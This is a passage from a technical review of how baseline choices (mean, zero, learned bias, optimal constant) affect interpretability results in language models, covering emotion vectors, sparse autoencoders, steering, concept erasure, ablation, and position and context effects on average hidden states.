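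On natural text, the vectors find emotional passages more reliably than emotional words. The Gemma 2 replication scored 25 million tokens from books, web pages and chat logs. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66 per cent of the time, so the problem comes partly from looking only at the highest scores. The emotion's own word appeared in 148 of the top documents but was the highest-scoring token in only nine. For 36 of the vectors, the highest-scoring token was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in anonymised chats. These placeholders were presumably rare in the stories and neutral dialogues. If so, neither the subtraction nor the removal could have corrected for them.

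A further problem is that centring the emotion vectors doesn't centre the scores. The score of a hidden state h on an emotion vector v is

h · v = (h − m) · v + m · v

and the last term is the same for every text. In the three-emotion example, a state at exactly the average of the emotions, (9, 2), scores 36 on joy, −22 on sadness and −14 on anger. It looks strongly joyful only because the analyst centred the vectors but measured the state from the origin.

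The Gemma 2 replication seems to have run into this problem. It used 12 prompts that each imply an emotion, such as news of a pet's death, and the intended emotion did not score highest on any of them. After subtracting each vector's average score over the 12 prompts, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average over the vectors did not change the rankings, because it shifts every emotion's score for that prompt by the same amount. The replication reports the improvement only as a clue, because it introduced the correction after the planned test had failed.

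### Centres that a sparse autoencoder learns

So far the analyst has chosen the baseline. A sparse autoencoder learns one. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's hidden states from features, each with its own direction, of which only a few are active at a time. In a common design, a hidden state h passes through two steps:

feature values z = f(W(h − b) + c)

rebuilt state = Dz + b

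W, D, b and c are learned. The function f sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to 0. The bias b is the centre, which the network subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) optimises the bias for given feature values, which makes it the mean state minus the average contribution of the features, so it generally differs from the mean. Suppose a coordinate is normally 5 and one feature raises it to 7 in 30 per cent of texts. The mean is 5.6, but the best bias is 5, the value without the feature. Feature values can't be negative, so the bias describes the state in which no feature is active. That state is closer to an absence of concepts than the average emotion is, though only for concepts the autoencoder has learned as features. The bias is also ambiguous if a feature is active on every text, because the constant part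 of that feature's contribution can then be assigned to either the feature or the bias.

Training often fails to bring the bias all the way to the mean. Simon and colleagues measure the difficulty by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/√tr(Σ), which compares the length of the mean μ with the spread around it. In experiments with artificial data, the bias covered about 99 per cent of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70 per cent after two million steps. The features learn to reproduce a large mean faster than the bias does, which leaves little error to move the bias further.

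A bias that starts at zero can also leave many features permanently inactive. If one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a feature with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate receives a constant +10 and is active on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never becomes active. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, 98 per cent of features were inactive at the start of training, and first setting the bias to the centre of the data reduced this to under 5 per cent. Setting the bias this way made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

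The method of finding the centre also matters here. In ModernBERT, a text model with some extreme tokens, 55 per cent of features were inactive at the start without centring. Using the mean as the bias raised this to 89 per cent, while using the geometric median reduced it to zero.

Subtracting a single centre cannot remove a component that is very large at a few tokens and small at the rest. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by the share of variance around the mean that it reproduces, and outlier tokens can supply nearly all of that variance. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variance around the mean but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values also used different features to reconstruct the dominant direction. In five strongly affected models, only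 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred from one training run to the next. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, at least 73 per cent of the most important features recurred.

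## What does the choice of baseline do to steering and ablation?

Researchers also need baselines for some changes to hidden states. Steering adds a vector to a state to change what the model writes, while ablation replaces part of a state to find out what that part does. Adding a vector requires no baseline, but removing a concept or switching off a component does, because the analyst has to decide what to put in its place.

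### Adding, removing and setting a concept

One can write any hidden state v as a reference point plus a displacement:

v = v₀ + Δv

Let r be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of a concept. The amount of the concept in v is then

r · Δv = r · v − r · v₀

The last term is the same for every state, so changing v₀ shifts all the amounts by the same constant. A description like this, with a linear part plus a constant, is called affine. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) uses one to edit concepts in hidden states.

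| Edit | New state | Depends on v₀? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an amount α | v + αr | No |
| Remove the concept | v − (r · v − r · v₀) r | Yes |
| Set the concept to level a | v + (a − r · v + r · v₀) r | Yes |

In the earlier example with three emotions, the average state for joy was (13, 2), the average states for sadness and anger both had a first coordinate of 7, and a neutral text lay at (10, 2). The direction of joy is r = (1, 0). The joyful state then contains 3 units of joy measured from the neutral text and 13 measured from the origin. Adding 2r moves it to (15, 2) and raises both amounts by 2. Removing joy moves it to (10, 2) if the baseline v₀ is the neutral text, but to (0, 2) if v₀ is the origin. (0, 2) isn't neutral, since it lies 7 units further from joy along r than sadness and anger do.

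The origin can still matter when an analyst only adds a vector. Adding the same vector changes a hidden state's direction less when the state is farther from the origin, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets each token's steering strength in proportion to that distance.

### Taking the common offset out of a steering vector

A simple way to make a steering vector is to average the hidden states over texts that show the desired behaviour. Jorgensen and colleagues explained in 2023 why this works poorly. In their model of hidden states, the noise cancels out over many texts, which leaves

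average = αf + b

where f represents the behaviour, α is its average strength and b is the offset that all texts share. If αf is (0, 1) and b is (10, 0), adding the average moves a state ten times as far along the offset as along the behaviour, although the state already contained the offset. Subtracting the mean over general text leaves only αf.

Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's states at layer 29 separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the tokens whose unembeddings had the largest dot products with each average. All three genres had the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the lists included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

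They then used the centred vectors for steering:

- GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. A centred vector from affectionate texts made the continuations less toxic and more positive than the uncentred version did. It also did better than an existing method that subtracts the state for "Hate" from the state for "Love".
- GPT-2 Small continued stories in one genre while a vector steered it towards another. Words typical of the new genre became more frequent, and words typical of the original one less frequent.
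- GPT-J performed six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples in the prompt. With steering at layer 15, its accuracy was 45.7 per cent with centred vectors and 29.2 per cent with uncentred ones. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

Centring didn't help at every layer of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the states are most anisotropic, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't seem to predict the gain. So a large offset in the steering vector doesn't always do harm, and they didn't establish what else affects whether centring helps.

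*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) notes that centring doesn't change a steering vector that is already the difference between two averages, because the mean cancels out. Mean-centring is therefore most useful for behaviours that, unlike "love" and "hate", have no obvious opposite, such as writing a fantasy story.

Later methods also subtract an average, but they differ in which average they use. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) follows Jorgensen and colleagues in averaging over a sample of GPT-2's training data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* subtracts the mean of the class means, which gives each class the same weight regardless of how many prompts it has.

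### Replacing a state instead of adding to it

The offset is useless in a vector that one adds to a state, but not in a point that replaces the state. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested this with six concepts that each have many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They represented a concept as a set of points

s = Lz + b

where the columns of L are directions in which the concept's instances differ, z is a list of random numbers centred on zero and b is an offset. If b is the average state for the concept, the set is an affine subspace, and if b is zero it is a linear one. They drew points from each set and moved the model's state part of the way towards them:

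new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × s

Another language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the prompt. A fourth rating measured how many different instances of the concept appeared, so a method that produced only dogs would score poorly on the concept "animals". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

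| Method, on Gemma-3-1B | Score |
|---|---|
| Affine subspaces, five ways of finding L | 1.54 to 1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Single direction from a difference of means | 1.04 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |
| Single direction learned by training | 0.68 |

The affine subspaces also scored higher than linear subspaces with the same L in all four models. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's average did nearly as well as points from the affine subspaces, so most of the benefit came from b. The random points did much worse on the other three models, where the directions in L mattered more.

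The comparison puts the origin at a disadvantage. The average state for animals contains both the offset that all texts share and whatever distinguishes animals. A linear subspace lacks both, so the experiment can't show which absence mattered. The random numbers in z are also negative as often as positive, so with b = 0 and a single direction, sampling would push half of the states away from the concept. The results therefore show that a set of replacement states needs a suitable centre, but they are weak evidence against single directions as steering vectors. Appapogu and colleagues did try adding vectors in the usual way, and the texts kept returning to a few instances.

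Prompting did comparatively better in the larger models. For days of the week, it scored between 1.80 and 1.87 on the three models other than Gemma-3-1B, higher than every affine subspace. Only a curve through the average states of all seven days did better, and only on Gemma-3-27B, where it scored 1.93.

### A strength that depends on the state

A fixed addition gives every state the same push, even if some states already contain plenty of the concept. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead calculate the strength from the state itself:

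h′ = h + (w · h + k) d

Here d is the steering direction, w is a list of weights and k is a constant. Training finds w and k separately for each layer. If w is zero, the formula adds a fixed amount. If d = r, w = −r and k = a + r · v₀, it sets the concept to level a, as in the table of edits above. The reference point is then part of k, so training can find a suitable value and nobody has to choose v₀.

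Hsu and colleagues compared this with steering at a fixed strength on 11 tasks, using the same directions for both. They learned w and k from only ten example answers per task.

| Model | Fixed strength | Contextual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% |

The gain varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 58.5 to 93.8 per cent on avoiding repetition and from 42 to 76 per cent on step-by-step arithmetic problems. It barely changed on making film reviews more positive, from 86.0 to 87.5 per cent, and fell from 81.8 to 77.0 per cent on writing in ornate vocabulary. Part of the overall gain may not be due to context, because the fixed method used one strength for all layers while the contextual method could adjust each layer separately.

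The extra flexibility also makes successful steering weaker evidence about what a direction represents. When steered along a random direction in each layer, Qwen2.5-7B reached 32.0 per cent with a fixed strength but 72.4 per cent with a contextual one, so much of the success in that case must come from w and k.

### Erasing a concept without moving the mean

Erasing a concept means changing the hidden states so that nobody can read the concept from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that stops linear classifiers from reading the concept while changing the states as little as possible. The formula relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean state. The classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so classes with equal means get equal average outputs.

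The formula is

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

and works in five steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ of all the states from x.
2. Multiply by W, which whitens the result so that the states vary equally in all directions.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original x.

Erasing the concept doesn't require the mean. Adding any constant vector to all the new states would keep the class means equal, so the concept would remain undetectable. But this would increase the average squared change by the vector's squared length, so the smallest change is the one that preserves the overall mean.

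Suppose joyful texts average (13, 2) and sad ones (7, 2), the two are equally common, and each group varies equally along both coordinates. LEACE moves both averages to (10, 2). Setting the first coordinate of every state to 0 would hide the emotion just as well, but would add 100 to the average squared change. If there were nine joyful texts for every sad one, the overall mean would be (12.4, 2), and LEACE would move both averages there. A linear classifier still couldn't tell joyful texts from sad ones, but their shared average would be much closer to joy than to sadness. An erased state is therefore typical of the data, but not necessarily neutral on the concept.

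*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can still rank one class above another when their means are equal. If one class always scores 0, and the other scores −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, both average 0, but the first class scores higher in 90 per cent of pairs. The paper also distinguishes equal means over the whole data set from equal means within each task category. Suppose female nurses and male surgeons score 1, while male nurses and female surgeons score −1. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 0 overall, yet the score reveals a nurse's gender perfectly. Removing this information would require a separate mean for each profession.

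LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to compute its formula. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used separate data to find the directions, train the classifiers and test them. LEACE left almost no detectable information about gender or profession in the text model BERT, but some information about the erased concepts was still detectable in the speech model HuBERT. When they instead removed the directions that an ordinary classifier uses, gender was still readable from what remained, even though those directions contained as much information about gender as the ones LEACE found. A concept can therefore be readable from several sets of directions, and removing one set needn't remove the others.

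Other affine edits move states to a chosen target. *Representation Surgery* (2024) extends the mathematics of erasure to steering states towards a particular class. *MidSteer* (2026) derives a formula for turning one concept into another, and the formula reduces to LEACE when the target is a constant. All of these methods control averages and correlations, but they don't ensure that an edited state resembles one that real text produces. *MANCE* (2026) proposes that edits disturb other concepts less when they keep states close to those that real text produces, and it estimates the directions in which those states vary in order to do this.

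### Switching off a component

To find out what an attention head or a feed-forward block does, researchers often replace its output and measure how much worse the model performs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that replacing the output with zero removes both its mean and the part that varies with the input, while replacing it with the mean removes only the varying part.

Suppose a component's mean output has length 3, and its deviation from that mean has an average squared length of 1. The table shows how far four common replacements lie from the original output.

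| Replacement | Question it answers | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Mean | How much does its variation between inputs matter? | 1 |
| Its output on another, random input | How much does it matter that the output fits this input? | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The constant that does least damage | How well can the model do without information from the component? | At least 1 |

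*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces an activation with the constant that best preserves the full model's predictions, which it finds by gradient descent starting from the mean. The mean itself would be the least damaging constant if damage were proportional to squared distance, but real networks aren't that simple. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from each constant it might produce, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

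Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, and each replacement can cause it in a different way:

- Zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that ablating to zero made it necessary to keep more components, because removing even an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter.
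- The mean may lie between clusters, where no real output lies.
- An output from another input is realistic by itself but may contradict the rest of the network, for example by indicating that a sentence is about Mary when other components indicate John.
- The optimised constant keeps such conflicts to a minimum but can't always avoid them.

An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared four replacements for a component's output, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the damage with an optimised constant was 11.1 per cent of that with zero, 33.0 per cent of that with the mean and 17.7 per cent of that with an output from another input. All four methods delete everything the component contributes about the input, so the extra damage comes from the replacement value itself, an effect called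 spoofing. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the damage measured by replacing the output with zero.

Zero also fails the test that Yao and colleagues propose for a privileged point. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a component. Translation symmetry is a reason to doubt that it is. In GPT-2, you can add a suitable constant vector to a head's output and subtract it from the layer's bias without changing what the model computes. Ablating the head to zero then removes the added vector too, so it has a different effect than before, while ablating the head to its mean has the same effect.

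### When the replacement changes the conclusion

The sentences about Mary and John are also the standard test for circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly perform a task alone. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 that preserved 87 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got results from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Replacing outputs with those from other sentences consistently gave lower figures than replacing them with means. The range also reflects other choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them.

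Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known, because its designers had compiled it from a program. At each position, it calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Ablating the connection to zero destroys this information, which makes the connection appear to be part of the circuit. If its value is instead replaced with one from another input, nothing changes, and the connection appears not to be part of the circuit. An earlier study had concluded that automatic methods for finding circuits made mistakes, but it compared their results with the circuit defined by zero ablation, while the methods themselves used values from other inputs. All three methods were perfect when compared with the circuit defined by the kind of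 ablation they used.

Neither version of the circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit for names to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take it as given that the model will output a name. The circuit that people found by hand compares better under Li and Janson's optimised constant. With the other replacements, automatic searches found smaller circuits that did 84 to 85 per cent less damage than the manual one, but with the optimised constant, the best circuit of the same size did only 29 per cent less.

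The clearest example of zero ablation giving a misleading result comes from an image model. Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and give the network space for general information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers in a small version of DINOv3 and measured how well a classifier could recognise images from the model's output.

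| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Zero | 25.4% |
| Mean over 5,000 images | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% |

The other rows show that the classifier needs only something that looks like a register, although ablating to zero makes the registers themselves seem indispensable. Similarly, LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations to be large, but they don't need to vary. Replacing activations with the mean isn't always harmless, however. When Parodi and colleagues used the mean to replace the token that summarises the image, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, the same as with zero.

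The choice of baseline can also make little difference in language models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Replacing their outputs with zero lowered the score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3. The difference is smaller than the variation between samples of problems. The model must depend mainly on how these heads' outputs vary between inputs, because replacing them with the mean removes only that variation.

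## How do position and prompt move the average representation?

The average hidden state changes with position in a text and from one text to another, so a mean that is a good baseline for one prompt can be a poor one for another. Song and Zhong measure these two changes separately in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*.

### Position effects and context effects

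They write each hidden state at a given layer as a sum:

hidden state = grand mean + position effect + context effect + remainder

The position effect is the average state at one position minus the grand mean, and the context effect is the average state over one text minus the grand mean. Suppose one coordinate has the values 12 and 10 at the two tokens of text A, and 8 at both tokens of text B.

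| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 12 | 10 | 11 | +1.5 |
| Text B | 8 | 8 | 8 | −1.5 |
| Average | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | |
| Position effect | +0.5 | −0.5 | | |

The first value, 12, is the sum of the grand mean (9.5), the position effect (0.5), the context effect (1.5) and a remainder (0.5). The remainders are 0.5 and −0.5 for A, and −0.5 and 0.5 for B. They arise because A exceeds B by 4 at the first token but only by 2 at the second, whereas the context effects alone would give a constant gap of 3. The squared deviations from the grand mean add up to 11, with 9 from the context effects, 1 from the position effects and 1 from the remainders. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance.

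The context effect is how far the mean for one text lies from the mean over all texts. The mean is 11 in A, 8 in B and 9.5 over both, so the effects are 1.5 and −1.5. These values depend on which other texts are in the sample. Adding a text C with the values 14 and 14 would raise the grand mean to 11 and change A's effect to 0 and B's to −3, although the gap between A and B would still be 3.

### The shape of the two effects

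Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, mostly with texts of 512 tokens. The position effects lie close to a subspace of roughly 8 to 13 dimensions, although the states have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Neighbouring positions have similar effects, so plotting the effects along the two main directions gives a smooth curve, often a spiral. The mean therefore follows a curved path as a text gets longer.

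BLOOM produced much the same curve for random tokens, so the curve doesn't depend on meaningful text. It does seem to depend on training with language, because a small transformer trained only to add numbers had position effects that jumped between neighbouring positions.

The table gives results for web text, averaged over layers. "Relative size" compares the size of the position effects with the size of the states minus the grand mean. Each is measured along the direction in which it is largest, so relative size isn't a share of the variance.

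| Model | Where position information enters | Relative size of position effects | Cosine of position and context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Input vectors | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Input vectors | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | Attention | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Attention | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Position moves the mean most in the two models that add a position vector to each input. In GPT-2, the relative size of the position effect falls from 1.00 at the input to 0.08 after the last layer, where position information is less necessary. Llama 2's low figure may be partly an artefact. Song and Zhong left out the first token because it distorts the measurements, but Llama 2 also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, which could inflate the overall spread and make the position effects look small.

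Context effects are more similar between passages from the same document than between passages from different documents. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the context effects of two passages was 0.44 within a document and 0.10 across documents. The difference was smaller in Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles, where the averages were 0.60 and 0.47.

The researchers also describe the position and context effects as nearly at right angles. If they are, a probe that measures a token's position along the position directions gives the same result whatever the topic. The description fits GPT-2 and BERT better than BLOOM and Llama 2, whose cosines exceed the roughly 0.1 that the researchers give for random vectors.

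### Positional vectors and the context window

In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used these averages to study why models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. Their positional vector is the average state at one position over 32,000 texts, which is the grand mean plus the position effect, as defined above. They trained several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. One version received no position information.

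Even in that version, every position had a recognisably different vector by the seventh layer, although only about the first four tokens did after the first layer. In a version whose tokens could attend only to the previous 512, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by about 512 with each layer. Position information therefore spreads from the start of the text through attention.

Dong and colleagues tested how much later tokens depend on the first four by removing parts of what those four contribute through attention. They used perplexity to measure how much this worsened the model's predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

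| Model | Unchanged | Positional vector removed | Only position effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no position information | 7.56 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| TinyLlama, rotary encoding | 6.06 | 12.28 | Over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 17.20 | Over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 37.92 | Over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 |

(Rotary encoding supplies position information inside attention, as in Llama 2.)

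In the last four models, removing the whole positional vector did far less damage than removing only the position effect, which leaves the grand mean in place. The first tokens are attention sinks, so any average content left in them probably reaches every later token in large amounts. For these tokens, the grand mean is a worse replacement than zero. A mean over first tokens alone would be a better baseline because it would keep the position effect.

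Beyond the training length, positional vectors move to places they never occupied during training. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.74 at its limit of 8,192 tokens to over 1,000 at twice that length. Attention from later tokens to the first ones fell from 0.47 to 0.005. In the TinyLlama versions that still worked on longer texts, the positional vectors beyond the limit stayed similar to those within it.

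In the version without position information, Dong and colleagues then subtracted each positional vector at layer 4, from the fifth token onwards, and added one from a stretched copy of the original curve. On books cut to 4,096 tokens, this lowered perplexity from over 1,000 to 15.6, slightly better than the 17.1 reached by an existing method. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 73.8, worse than the existing method's 46.6. The results show that the average state at a position affects what the model computes, at least in the small models that the researchers trained.

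### Two ways for a prompt to move the mean

The four-part decomposition doesn't distinguish between two causes of a context effect: texts can contain different tokens, or the same tokens can have different representations. Suppose that tokens of type x always have the value 4 and tokens of type y always have 10. A text with equal numbers of both averages 7, and one with three y's for every x averages 8.5. The mean has moved by 1.5 although no token's representation has changed. The mean would also move if the two texts contained the same tokens but x had a different value in one of them.

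The method that Adler and colleagues use can help to separate them, because it starts from the average state of each token type. They call it a mean-field analysis, after a technique in physics that replaces many individual interactions with their average. In place of the attention that one token pays to another in a particular text, they use the average attention that tokens of type s pay to all tokens of type t, written P(s, t). The calculation runs as follows:

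1. Start with the input vector of each token type.
2. For each attention head, compute the vector that an average token of each type t would pass on, and call it v(t).
3. Add to the state of type s the sum of P(s, t) × v(t) over all types t, for every head.
4. Run the layer's feed-forward block once on the result and add its output.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the next layer.

For example, suppose that "cat" is at (1, 1) and a layer has one head. On average, "cat" gives 0.6 of its attention to "the" and 0.4 to "cat", and these types contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The head then adds 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 0.4), which moves "cat" to (2.2, 1.4). After step 1, the calculation needs only the average attention and the model's weights, not the measured states of ordinary tokens.

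Two approximations make this possible. The first treats attention as unrelated to what the attended token passes on. Suppose a word passes on +1 and −1 equally often, and a head gives it an attention of 0.9 when it passes on +1 and 0.1 when it passes on −1. The true average contribution is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, but the mean-field value is the average attention times the average content, 0.5 × 0 = 0. The second approximation applies nonlinear steps to an average instead of averaging their results. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns −2 and 2 into 0 and 2, which average 1, but applying it to the average of −2 and 2 gives 0.

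### How well the prediction works

Adler and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They tracked the 1,000 most frequent token types, which make up 64 to 68 per cent of the tokens in web text, and pooled the rest. They centred the predicted and measured centroids before comparing them by cosine, because the centroids lie far from zero in most layers.

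In GPT-2, the cosine was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. The table shows averages over all layers for the full method and seven simpler alternatives.

| What replaces the model's attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention between types | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Nothing: each type runs alone after a start marker | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
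| How often words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| One attention pattern shared by all types | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Equal attention to every type | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.061 |
| Attention patterns shuffled between types | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| The first layer's average, used in every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |
| One average over all layers | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.114 |

A type's identity explains much of the result, since running each type alone already gives 0.797 in GPT-2. Average attention brings a larger improvement in Qwen-3. Some of Qwen-3's lowest scores reflect a numerical instability. When the researchers held a few outsized coordinates at their usual values, the score for nearby words rose from 0.258 to 0.498 and the score for one average over all layers rose from 0.114 to 0.622, though both remained well below the full method's score.

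The type of text has a moderate effect. Average attention from books published before 1919 predicted GPT-2's centroids on web text with a cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.91 for average attention from web text.

The method did worse on the two Llama models, with cosines of 0.72 for the larger and 0.50 for the smaller. Average attention predicted the attention output of each single layer about as well as in the other models, so it didn't cause the drop. In the smaller Llama, one early feed-forward block enlarged the accumulated error 17-fold. Applying the feed-forward block to an average was also the main source of error elsewhere.

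These scores give little information about where the centre is, because Adler and colleagues subtract the mean of the predicted centroids from the predictions and the mean of the measured centroids from the measurements. The predicted centroids could therefore all be off by the same vector and still get a perfect score. The method does predict well how the types are arranged around their common mean.

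### A baseline for a single prompt

A second version of the method predicts what each head would add in a particular prompt if only the prompt's token types mattered. It multiplies the average attention from a token of type s to a single token of type t by the number of type t tokens in the prompt, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the averages are 0.1 for "the" and 0.2 for "cat", and the prompt contains one "the" and two "cat"s. The products are 0.1 and 0.4, so the expected attention is 0.2 and 0.8. If the two types usually pass on (2, 0) and (0, 1), the expected output is (0.4, 0.8).

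The deviation is 1 minus the cosine between the expected and the actual output. If the head actually adds (0.8, 0.4), the cosine is 0.8 and the deviation is 0.2. Shuffling the prompt's earlier tokens doesn't change the expected output, so anything in the actual output that depends on word order contributes to the deviation.

Adler and colleagues measured the deviation, averaged over all heads, for four kinds of prompt. They also measured how much the model's loss rose when they replaced every head's output with the expected output. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so an increase of 1 (one nat) divides that probability by about 2.7.

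| Prompt | GPT-2: deviation | GPT-2: loss increase | Gemma-2: deviation | Gemma-2: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens that start to repeat | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

The deviation is largest where the model can find the answer only in the prompt, either by continuing a repetition or by inferring a task such as giving the opposite of a word. But in GPT-2 it is the same for web text as for random tokens, even though using the expected outputs makes predictions worse on web text and slightly better on random tokens. Random sequences are unlike ordinary text, so attention in them departs from its average without helping the model. Within each kind of prompt, the deviation is also almost unrelated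 to how much word order matters to the model's prediction.

The researchers therefore split the deviation into two parts, one due to unusual attention and the other due to tokens passing on something unusual for their type. The second part does distinguish web text from random tokens. It is 0.11 for web text against 0.07 for random tokens in GPT-2, and 0.18 against 0.08 in Gemma-2. It also corresponds to the second cause of a context effect, a change in the representations of the same tokens.

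### Moving a prompt's shift to another prompt

If prompts for a task shift a head's average output, adding that shift to an unrelated prompt might make the model perform the task. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that the summed average outputs of a few heads can have this effect. Adler and colleagues first subtracted the expected output from each average, then added the result to prompts that contained a single word and no examples.

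The effect of the subtraction depended on which heads were used. With ten heads in Gemma-2 chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, it raised accuracy from 57 to 82 per cent on opposites and from 47 to 87 per cent on past tenses, and it did not lower accuracy on four other tasks. With heads chosen by the size of their deviation, it never helped and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy.

In GPT-2, such a shift can move the model towards a category of answer without supplying the right answer. When the researchers added the shift from prompts about capital cities, GPT-2 answered all 120 test queries with a capital, but almost never the right one. Adding the average without the subtraction produced no capitals.

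### When attention stops being average

Adler and colleagues also followed three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters) through 19 stages of training. At each stage, they took the tokens that belong to the 1,000 tracked types, which make up 65 per cent of all tokens, and replaced every head's output at those tokens with the expected output for the prompt.

For about the first 100 training steps, replacing attention with average attention changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while training reduced the loss by more than three nats. The replacement had little effect because attention was still close to its random starting state, in which a head's attention per token varied between types by a factor of only about 1.5. At this stage, a prompt affected the model's predictions almost entirely through which tokens it contained.

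The replacement began to raise the loss at about step 128, and the increase grew rapidly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Pythia models develop induction heads during those later steps. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The change came after the same amount of text in all three models, despite their different sizes. By the end of training, a head's attention varied between types by a factor of more than 20.

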